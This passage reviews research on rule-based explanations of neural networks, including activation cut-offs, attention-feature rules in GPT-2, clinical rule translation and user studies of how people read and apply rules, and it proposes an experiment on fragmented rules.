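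The cut-off chosen for "strongly" can make the same rule look good or bad. Suppose a feature in a driving network has an activation of v − 10 when the speed v is above 10, and is inactive otherwise. If 800 of the 1,000 decisions are made at speeds above 10, and 200 at speeds above 20, the rule "v > 20" is always right under both cut-offs below, but its recall differs.

| Cut-off on the activation | Cases to describe | Recall of "v > 20" |
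|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 25% |
| 10 | 200 | 100% |

With real data, a higher cut-off can leave a smaller, more uniform group of cases, so that one rule captures more of it. The group can also become too small or unusual for Skope-rules to find any rule. In an earlier version of the work, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) saw both effects on census data about income. As they raised the cut-off, the average recall of the rules went up, but fewer features had any rule.

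This pattern did not hold for every dataset. On recordings of hand gestures, lowering the cut-off reduced both the number of features with a rule and the recall of those rules. On spam emails, both figures fluctuated without a clear trend. The full version of the method therefore tries five cut-offs for each dataset and keeps the one that gives the most features a rule. It uses recall only to break ties, so it can select a cut-off with poor recall over one with much better recall that gives slightly fewer features a rule.

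Elhadri and colleagues required a precision of 100% from Skope-rules and accepted any recall above 20%. The rules are short, with an average of 2.4 conditions, but several of them are nearly identical. These three come from the income data:

| Feature | Rule for when it is strongly active | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Not married, aged 37.5 or under, education level below 12 | 61% |
| 8 | Not married, aged 34.5 or under, education level below 12 | 56% |
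| 54 | Not married, aged 31.5 or under, education level below 13 | 55% |

(Elhadri and colleagues call this recall "coverage".)

Everyone who satisfies the rule for feature 8 also satisfies the rule for feature 9. The autoencoder may have divided one pattern, young unmarried people with less education, into three features. Alternatively, the features may differ in the 40% or so of cases that their rules miss. The rules don't show which explanation is right, and if the autoencoder did divide the pattern, deleting conditions from the rules wouldn't help. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that some rules are redundant and leave pruning to future work.

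The number of features also makes individual decisions hard to follow. An average decision has about 29 active features on the income data and 115 on the forest-type data. Each rule has about two conditions, so explaining a single decision on the forest-type data takes roughly 250 conditions.

Elhadri and colleagues call the network fully interpretable, which seems too strong because its predictions depend on how active each feature is, even in cases that fall below the cut-off or that the rule misses. They don't report a direct test, which would replace every feature with a yes or no from its rule and count how often the network's prediction stays the same. They do show that the network predicts well. On the gesture data, its macro F1 (a score from 0 to 1) was 0.634, about the same as an ordinary neural network's and far above a decision tree's 0.448.

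### Rules for attention features

Language models present a harder problem, because a feature can depend on combinations of words that are far apart. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, studied this in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They looked at features of its attention heads, the parts of the model that combine information from the current word and earlier ones. They describe three types of rule:

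- A **skip-gram rule** requires an earlier word and a current word. For example, the name of a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.
- An **absence rule** describes an exception. "Montreal" followed later by "speaks" makes "English" less likely.
- A **counting rule** depends on how often a word appears, or on whether it appears more often than another word.

Skope-rules learns from examples, but Friedman and colleagues take their candidate rules from the model's weights. They calculate two scores. The attention score measures how strongly something in the current position directs attention to something earlier, and the value score measures how much the earlier item then activates the feature they want to explain. The procedure has four steps:

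1. Find the 100 earlier items with the highest value scores.
2. For each of them, find the 100 current items with the highest attention scores, which gives 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs, either by the product of their two scores or by how much each pair affects the feature on a sample of text.
4. Join the best pairs with OR, and predict that the feature is active whenever any of them is present.

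One first-layer feature needs little more than a single pair of words, "If" followed later by "then". Another feature, about cars, needs many pairs, including "vehicle" with "sober", "vehicle" with "cruise", "vehicles" with "cruise" and "truck" with "sober". These pairs look like fragments of one rule, split by vocabulary. A person would probably write that rule as "a word for a motor vehicle followed by a word about driving", but this requires a condition broader than a single word.

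Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. Features in later layers were harder to predict and needed more pairs. Their rules are also harder to read, because the items in them are usually other learned features instead of words, and each of those features needs its own description.

The scoring makes the rules look more precise than they would be on ordinary text. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues compared the passages that activated it most strongly with an equal number of random passages that didn't activate it. Suppose a rule detects 90% of active cases and wrongly applies to 5% of inactive ones. Its precision is 95% if half of the cases are active, but only 15% if 1% are, which may be more realistic for a specialised feature. They point out that random passages rarely resemble the active ones, so the test seldom includes the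 near misses that would reveal an overly broad rule. They also count precision as 100% when a rule never applies.

Skip-gram rules can also miss exceptions. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "://" is followed later by "com", unless the address contains "twitter". The skip-gram rule lacks this condition, much as "x ≤ 0, so steer right" lacks "v ≤ 20". Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram pattern also contained a distracting item like "twitter". When Friedman and colleagues added a distracting word to the text, the feature became less active, and adding more copies weakened it further. The paper's figures for how many features have such exceptions vary from over a quarter in the first layer to a majority overall.

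Counting rules are even harder to extract. One feature in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" appears several times, and no rule about a single pair of words can express this. Friedman and colleagues found only a few examples, so it isn't clear how common such features are.

### Translating hidden rules into measurements

Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, combine the two jobs. They first find rules that predict a diagnosis from a network's internal numbers, then look for readable rules that describe the same patients. They used six datasets, most of them medical, and treated each as follows:

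1. Train a network that summarises each patient's record as a list of 16 to 128 numbers, called latent dimensions.
2. Train a decision tree on these numbers and select rules from it, such as "z₅ > 0.44 and z₁₁ ≤ −0.21, so diabetic".
3. Find the five measurements in the patient's record that most influence the latent dimensions in the rule.
4. Train a tree with at most two splits in a row to predict, from those measurements, whether a patient satisfies the latent rule. Its most confident leaf gives the translated rule.

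The diabetes rule above translates to "glucose above 127.5 and body mass index above 29.8, so diabetic". A doctor can check this against a patient's chart, which is impossible with z₅.

The latent rules covered 5% to 15% of test patients, and the translated rules covered 15% to 40%. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues explain that the translated rules cover more patients because their conditions on measurements are less strict. They do not report how this affects precision. They give an average of 97% for the latent rules about heart disease, but no corresponding figure for any translated rules.

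The closest substitute is balanced accuracy, which the paper calls AUROC. It averages the share of patients with the predicted diagnosis whom the rule covers and the share of patients without it whom the rule leaves out. Translation reduced it from 0.985 to 0.717 for heart disease. The coverage range can't apply to this dataset, because a balanced accuracy of 0.985 requires a rule to cover at least 97% of patients with the predicted diagnosis, which is over 40% of all patients. On four of the other five datasets, balanced accuracy rose after translation, and on the fifth it hardly changed.

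A translation with higher balanced accuracy than its latent rule may help with diagnosis, but the increase is a bad sign if the translation is meant to explain the rule. In the paper's example from a national diabetes survey, the latent rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.55 and its translation has 0.76. A translation that covered the same patients would also score 0.55, so this one must cover substantially different patients.

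The coverage figures suggest the same thing. If a latent rule covers 10% of patients and its translation covers 30%, at most a third of the patients who satisfy the translation can also satisfy the latent rule. The translation may still agree with the network's final diagnosis, but Lotfian Delouee and colleagues don't report that comparison either. They compare the translated rules with the patients' true diagnoses, and describe the rules as independently trained trees, not approximations of a black box.

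The translated rules are therefore best understood as new diagnostic rules that the network helped to find. On five of the six datasets, they diagnosed patients more accurately than rules learned directly from the measurements, with balanced accuracy higher by 0.04 to 0.23. These results are not fully independent of the test data, because the method used test patients to choose which five measurements to consider.

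Even an unfaithful translation can help people notice mistakes. One translated rule predicts heart disease when a patient's maximum heart rate is above 149 and ST depression (a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise) is 1.4 or less. Doctors generally regard a high maximum heart rate and a low ST depression as reassuring, so the labels may be reversed or the translation may be wrong. A doctor who saw only the latent version of the rule, "z₁₂ ≤ 0.15 and z₁ > 0.33", would have had no reason to suspect either problem.

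## Testing whether people can use the rules

A doctor can check a rule about heart rate against what she already knows, but that doesn't mean she can use the rule to predict what a model will do. Researchers have tested how well people use rules in several ways, and an explanation that does well on one test can do badly on another. It helps to keep four outcomes apart:

- **Prediction:** can people predict the model's output on new cases?
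- **Abstention:** do they notice when an explanation doesn't apply, and decline to predict?
- **Speed:** how long do they take?
- **Preference:** which explanation do they like or find convincing?

Precision, coverage and length should affect these outcomes differently.

| Outcome | Precision | Coverage | Length and number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Limits how often a careful reader is right | Limits how many cases a reader can predict | More text leaves more room for mistakes |
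| Abstention | No direct effect | Determines how many cases call for abstention | More conditions to check |
| Speed | No direct effect | Little effect | More to read |
| Preference | Matters if readers see the figure | Matters if readers see the figure | Could go either way |

Real readers may not follow rules this carefully. Suppose someone reads "x ≤ 0 and v > 20, so brake" and then sees a car with x = 1 and v = 25. The rule doesn't apply, so she should abstain. If she ignores the condition on x and predicts braking, she will be right, because that condition is irrelevant. But if she also ignores the speed condition in "x ≤ 0 and v ≤ 20, so steer right", she will be wrong about every car with x ≤ 0 and v > 20. A test that counts only correct predictions would count her misuse of the braking rule as a success.

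### Predicting with Anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues compared Anchors with LIME, which gives each feature a weight, by testing both on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students worked with a model that predicts income and another that predicts whether a released prisoner will be rearrested. They saw Anchors rules for one model and LIME explanations for the other.

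For each model, a student first looked at ten predictions without explanations, then tried to predict the model's output on ten new cases. The student then saw one explanation and predicted ten more cases, and did the same after a second explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

The students also predicted how a third model would answer questions about two images, with 20 questions before seeing explanations and 20 after. They saw LIME explanations for one image and Anchors rules for the other. The LIME explanations had at most five terms, and the Anchors rules had one to five conditions.

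Each cell below shows the students' precision when they made a prediction, the share of cases where they made one, and the average time per prediction.

| Explanations seen | Income | Rearrest | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8%, 79.6%, 29.8 s | 83.1%, 63.5%, 35.7 s | 61.5%, 39.8%, 18.7 s | 68.4%, 30.8%, 13.9 s |
| LIME, one | 68.3%, 89.2%, 28.5 s | 98.1%, 55.4%, 24.6 s | 57.5%, 71.5%, 8.6 s | 76.3%, 54.2%, 11.1 s |
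| Anchors, one | 100%, 43.1%, 13.0 s | 97.8%, 24.6%, 14.4 s | 93.0%, 31.9%, 5.4 s | 98.9%, 27.3%, 3.7 s |
| LIME, two | 89.9%, 78.5%, 37.8 s | 72.9%, 63.1%, 24.4 s | | |
| Anchors, two | 87.4%, 62.3%, 10.5 s | 95.8%, 45.4%, 19.2 s | | |

Students were faster with Anchors than with LIME in all six comparisons and more precise in four. They were slightly more precise with LIME on rearrest after one explanation and on income after two. On the first image, students who saw LIME were less precise than students without any explanation, although they answered far more often.

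Students answered fewer questions with Anchors, so they made fewer correct predictions. Based on the study's figures, after one explanation of the income model, students with LIME made roughly 61 correct and 28 wrong predictions per 100 cases, compared with 43 correct and none wrong for students with Anchors. Giving up 18 correct predictions to avoid 28 errors is usually worthwhile. For the rearrest model, students with Anchors gave up about 30 correct predictions per 100 cases and avoided less than one error, which makes sense only if errors are extremely harmful.

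Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that students with Anchors knew to choose "I don't know" when the explanation did not cover a case. The results fit that conclusion but don't test it directly, because they didn't report whether a rule applied to each case the students answered. On the test data, the average Anchors rule for rearrest covered at most 6.8% of cases. Students who had seen one rule answered 24.6% of theirs. They may have seen an unusually broad rule, or answered some cases the rule didn't cover, perhaps by drawing on the ten predictions they had seen earlier.

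The samples were also small. The percentages are consistent with 13 students answering ten cases each, so 24.6% would mean only 32 predictions.

Of the 26 students Ribeiro and colleagues asked, 21 preferred Anchors and 24 thought they would be more precise with it. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but were more precise with Anchors. Preference mostly matched performance here, but the students were comparing two kinds of explanation, so their answers are weak evidence of whether people prefer short rules to long ones.

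### Rule sets against rule lists

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec compared their interpretable decision sets with rule lists. People described the boundaries between a model's decisions faster and more accurately with decision sets than with rule lists, according to *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

The hidden conditions in rule lists may explain the difference, because a reader has to look back at earlier lines to find them. However, the sets and lists came from different learning programs, so they may have differed in more than their format.

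The result also shows that shorter text can be harder to use. The driving list is shorter than the equivalent rule set because it leaves out "v ≤ 20" twice, but the reader still has to account for that condition.

### Lines, repetition and new concepts

Lage and colleagues studied what makes one rule set harder to use than another. They wrote rule sets by hand and told participants that the rules came from a machine learning system that recommends meals or medicines to aliens. Because the recommendations were for aliens, participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine.

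Participants answered three kinds of question. They chose a recommendation that fitted the rules, checked whether a given recommendation fitted them, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and excluded those who failed the practice questions, leaving 52 to 70 in each.

The table shows how much each change added to the average response time. Lage and colleagues measured time only for correct answers.

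| Change | Values tested | Added time, medicines | Added time, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2, 5 or 10 lines | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more term in each line's output | 2 or 5 terms | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more new concept | 1, 3 or 5 concepts | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| Defining concepts on separate lines instead of writing them out where needed | | 13.0 s | 7.9 s |
| One more appearance of each input condition | 2 to 5 appearances | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

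Here, a new concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once. The number of new concepts and the way the rules presented them had statistically significant effects for both meals and medicines. Repeating conditions had no significant effect for either. The number of lines and the length of their outputs had significant effects for only one. The paper reports these effects for meals in its text, but the p-values in its table are significant for medicines instead.

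None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably coped with harder rules by taking longer. In pilot studies, asking people to answer quickly or within a time limit made them much less accurate. People who have to decide quickly, such as drivers or busy doctors, might therefore make more mistakes when the rules are harder.

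The kind of question affected participants' performance more than most changes to the rules did. Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a changed fact would alter the answer than to choose a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. A rule set that helps someone predict what a car will do may therefore be less helpful for working out what it would have done at a lower speed.

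### What this suggests about fragmented rules

Fragmentation adds lines to a rule set and repeats conditions. Lage and colleagues didn't compare fragmented and merged versions of the same rules, so applying their results to fragmentation is an inference.

If three irrelevant sign tests split the braking rule into eight, the reader has seven more lines to read, which would add seven or eight seconds at about one second per line. The repeated condition "v > 20" might add little more time, and a careful reader would probably still predict correctly.

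This estimate could be too low. Lage and colleagues lengthened the outputs, whereas each of the eight rules here has three extra input conditions. They chose outputs because readers had to process them in full but could quickly scan the input conditions for relevant words. The eight braking rules differ only in their signs, so scanning for "v" finds all eight, and the reader has to compare the other conditions to find the rule that applies.

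Every question in the experiments also had an answer in the rules, so the experiments didn't test whether people abstain when no rule applies. Such a test matters when a program has dropped some fragments for low coverage. Having all eight braking rules slows a reader by a few seconds, but someone given only one can't learn from it what the car does in the other seven situations.

The results also suggest that some repairs can slow readers down by introducing a new concept. A rule about |x| can replace two rules about x, and a condition such as "at least three of these five are true" can replace ten rules, but the reader has to understand the concept in each. In the alien experiments, one more concept added about as much time as five or six more lines. Replacing ten rules might therefore save time, while replacing two might not. Readers who already know what |x| means would probably need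 less time than people learning an invented concept.

### Why people may find longer rules more convincing

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, found no preference for shorter rules, though we might expect one if longer rule sets take more time to use. They showed people pairs of rules, usually a shorter and a longer one, and asked which was more plausible. The rules predicted traffic accidents in countries, quality of living in cities, film ratings, and whether mushrooms are poisonous.

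They collected 1,002 judgments of 158 pairs and calculated the correlation between rule length and plausibility. A positive correlation means that people favoured longer rules.

| Topic | Correlation (Kendall's τ) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of living | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Films | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

People favoured longer rules for cities and mushrooms and had no clear preference for the other two topics.

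Some participants may have misread "and". The sentence "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means he invited both groups, so a reader might think an extra condition makes a rule broader. To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues gave a second group additional screening questions that required the logical meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28). The share of people who failed the screening also rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

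Another explanation is that extra conditions make a rule sound more like a description of a typical case. Fürnkranz and colleagues compare this to an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, who described a politically active woman named Linda. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Extra conditions can similarly make a rule more convincing even if it applies less often.

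A single condition that seems relevant may be enough to make a rule plausible. Fürnkranz and colleagues had different participants rate the plausibility of rules and the relevance of individual conditions. Rules tended to seem more plausible when their most relevant condition scored higher. The effect was clear for rules about cities but absent for rules about traffic accidents. Adding an irrelevant condition could therefore make a rule more persuasive if the condition sounds relevant. "The road is wet and v > 20, so brake" might convince more people than "v > 20, so brake", even if the controller ignores the road surface.

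A rule's plausibility and usability can differ because judging a rule is a different task from applying it. Fürnkranz and colleagues define a model as more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and as more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. They tested only plausibility, so participants never had to use a rule to make a prediction, and they chose topics that participants could understand but not judge reliably. Additional conditions can make a rule more convincing but slower to apply.

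These results are also weak evidence in favour of fragmented rules, because Fürnkranz and colleagues mostly paired rules that covered similar numbers of cases, while a fragment is both longer and narrower than the rule it came from. A long rule can cover as many cases as a short one. For example, two of their rules for poisonous mushrooms are right every time, and one has a single condition, a foul odour, and covers 2,160 mushrooms, while the other has five conditions and covers 2,192.

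### Showing precision to the reader

In another experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues added each film rule's precision and support to its description. People then tended to find rules with higher precision more plausible (a correlation of 0.24), but support had no clear effect (−0.08). Without these figures, neither precision nor support was related to plausibility.

This is a problem for narrow rules, which can have perfect precision by chance. A rule that is right on all 5 of its cases may seem as convincing as one that is right on all 200. Showing the lower end of the 95% interval instead of the raw precision might help, since readers would not have to adjust for support themselves. Fürnkranz and colleagues did not test this.

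### Earlier studies and explanations with more detail

Fürnkranz and colleagues also review earlier studies with conflicting results. In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues found that people answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently when using larger models. That same year, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students which of two models was easier to understand. The students chose larger models for data about labour agreements, which they were expected to know something about, and smaller ones for data about contact lenses. In 1993, Kononenko reported that medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree because they were too short.

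The results conflict less if we separate them by what each study measured. Huysmans and colleagues tested how well people used the models, while the other two studies measured people's opinions of them. Familiarity with the subject also seems to matter, because an expert may expect an explanation to mention facts that are unnecessary for the model's prediction.

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, found a similar preference for detail. They showed 123 members of the public and five industry experts explanations of a logical reasoning system's conclusions about ships and weather. Participants generally preferred more complex explanations but did not want the low-level logical steps. They also gave lower ratings to complex explanations that included common sense or unnecessary background. People may welcome a longer explanation when the extra detail helps them see how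 the causes fit together. An irrelevant sign test doesn't help them see this, although a reader may not realise it.

### Layout can matter more than length

In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) showed 338 people the same 18 rules and varied only how the rules looked. Each rule had up to three conditions, and the set covered eight features. One group saw the rules as ordinary lines of text. The other three groups saw tables with a column for each feature and the values shown as words, graphics or both.

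In a pilot study with diabetes data, people guessed the answers without paying much attention to the rules, so Yuan and colleagues renamed the features after minerals and invented a disease.

People took about 40 seconds to answer a question about what the rules predict when the rules were written as ordinary text. They took 18 to 19 seconds less when the rules were laid out in columns, and their accuracy stayed close to 100%. They also answered questions about which features lead to a given prediction 7 to 11 seconds faster. The reduction for prediction questions is about twice what Lage and colleagues found when they cut a rule set from ten lines to two, although the tasks were too different for an exact comparison.

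Columns might also help people notice fragmentation. The rules "x ≤ 0 and v > 20, so brake" and "x > 0 and v > 20, so brake" would appear as two rows that differ only in the column for x, so a reader could merge them by eye. Merging eight fragments scattered through a long list of text would be much harder.

A typical question in the study asked for the most common prediction among the rules that match a person with a high calcium value. In a longer account of the study, *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), Yuan, Nov and Bertini treat such comparisons as the way people estimate an output when they know only some of a case's features. This method counts rules rather than cases, so fragmentation could also make an output seem more common than it is. For example, if braking has eight rules and each kind of steering has one, eight of the ten rules predict braking, even though the controller brakes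 in only 20% of decisions.

### Explanations of an agent's behaviour

In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested decision trees that describe how an agent moves through a maze. Small trees had four or five leaves, and large ones had nine or ten. Participants saw the agent's position and predicted its next move. Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of the 87 people for failing the practice questions, which left 51 participants.

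Complete trees gave the agent's move at every leaf. Others had "same as Alice" at some leaves, which referred to a simple strategy participants had memorised. Participants were faster with complete trees when both trees were large or when only the complete tree was small. When the tree that referred to Alice was smaller, it had no clear advantage.

Halving the number of leaves therefore didn't save time if the reader had to remember something that the tree left out. This fits the findings that people were slower when a rule set defined its concepts on separate lines, and that they did better with rule sets than with lists that used "else". The number of rules matters, but so does whether each rule contains everything the reader needs.

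Tree size had no obvious effect on accuracy. Participants given complete trees predicted 83% and 86% of moves correctly in the two small-tree conditions, and 84% and 90% in the two large-tree conditions. The small and large trees described different strategies, so the study's design did not isolate the effect of size.

### A direct test of fragmentation

None of these studies compared fragmented and merged rules for the same model. An experiment could do this with the driving controller. Suppose it also records whether the temperature and humidity inside the car are above average, but ignores both. Participants would be randomly assigned to one of three groups:

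| Group | Rules for braking | Rules for steering right | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Fragmented | 8 | 1 | 60% |
| Fragmented and filtered | 1 of the 8 | 1 | 42.5% |

The merged braking rule is "v > 20". Each of the eight fragments adds a different combination of lane side, temperature and humidity to that rule, and all eight cover the same number of cases. The rule for steering right is "x ≤ 0 and v ≤ 20". Every rule is 100% precise.

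The main comparison is between the merged and fragmented groups, whose rules cover the same cases. The third group has as many rules as the merged group but less coverage, so it would show what readers lose when a program discards most of the fragments.

All three sets leave out steering left, so that the correct response to some cases is to abstain. Participants might guess the missing rule from their knowledge of driving, so the experiment should rename the features and outputs, as Yuan and colleagues did. It should also use the same layout for every group and leave out the precision and support figures, since participants may respond to those instead of the rules.

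Each participant would see new cases one at a time and say which rule applies, if any, and what the model will do. The test should include equal numbers of braking, right-turn and left-turn cases. To discourage guessing, participants could earn one point for a correct prediction, lose four for a wrong one, and get none for "I don't know". Predicting is then worthwhile only for someone more than 80% sure.

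The experiment should score two things separately:

- among cases that a rule covers, the share for which the participant predicts the right output;
- among cases that no rule covers, the share for which the participant says that no rule applies and declines to predict.

The measures from the Anchors study can't replace these scores. Suppose the rules cover 60 of 100 cases. One person answers exactly those 60 and gets 54 right. Another answers 40 of the covered cases correctly, skips the other 20, and guesses on 20 uncovered cases, getting 14 of those right. Both answered 60% of cases with 90% precision, but the first abstained on all 40 uncovered cases and the second on only 20.

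If participants can look at the rules throughout, most may get nearly everything right, as in the study by Yuan and colleagues, and fragmentation would then affect only their speed. A second round without the rules in view would test whether people can remember them, and one braking rule should be easier to remember than eight. This matters for a passenger or driver who can't consult a list.

The experiment would need only about 63 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that individual abstention scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The studies by Lage and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues had groups of roughly this size. Repeating the experiment with rules from several real models would show whether the result depends on this particular controller.

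After the last prediction, participants should rate how convincing they found the rules. If the group shown fragmented rules gives higher ratings but predicts less accurately or abstains less reliably, then asking people which rules they prefer is a poor way to choose between explanations.
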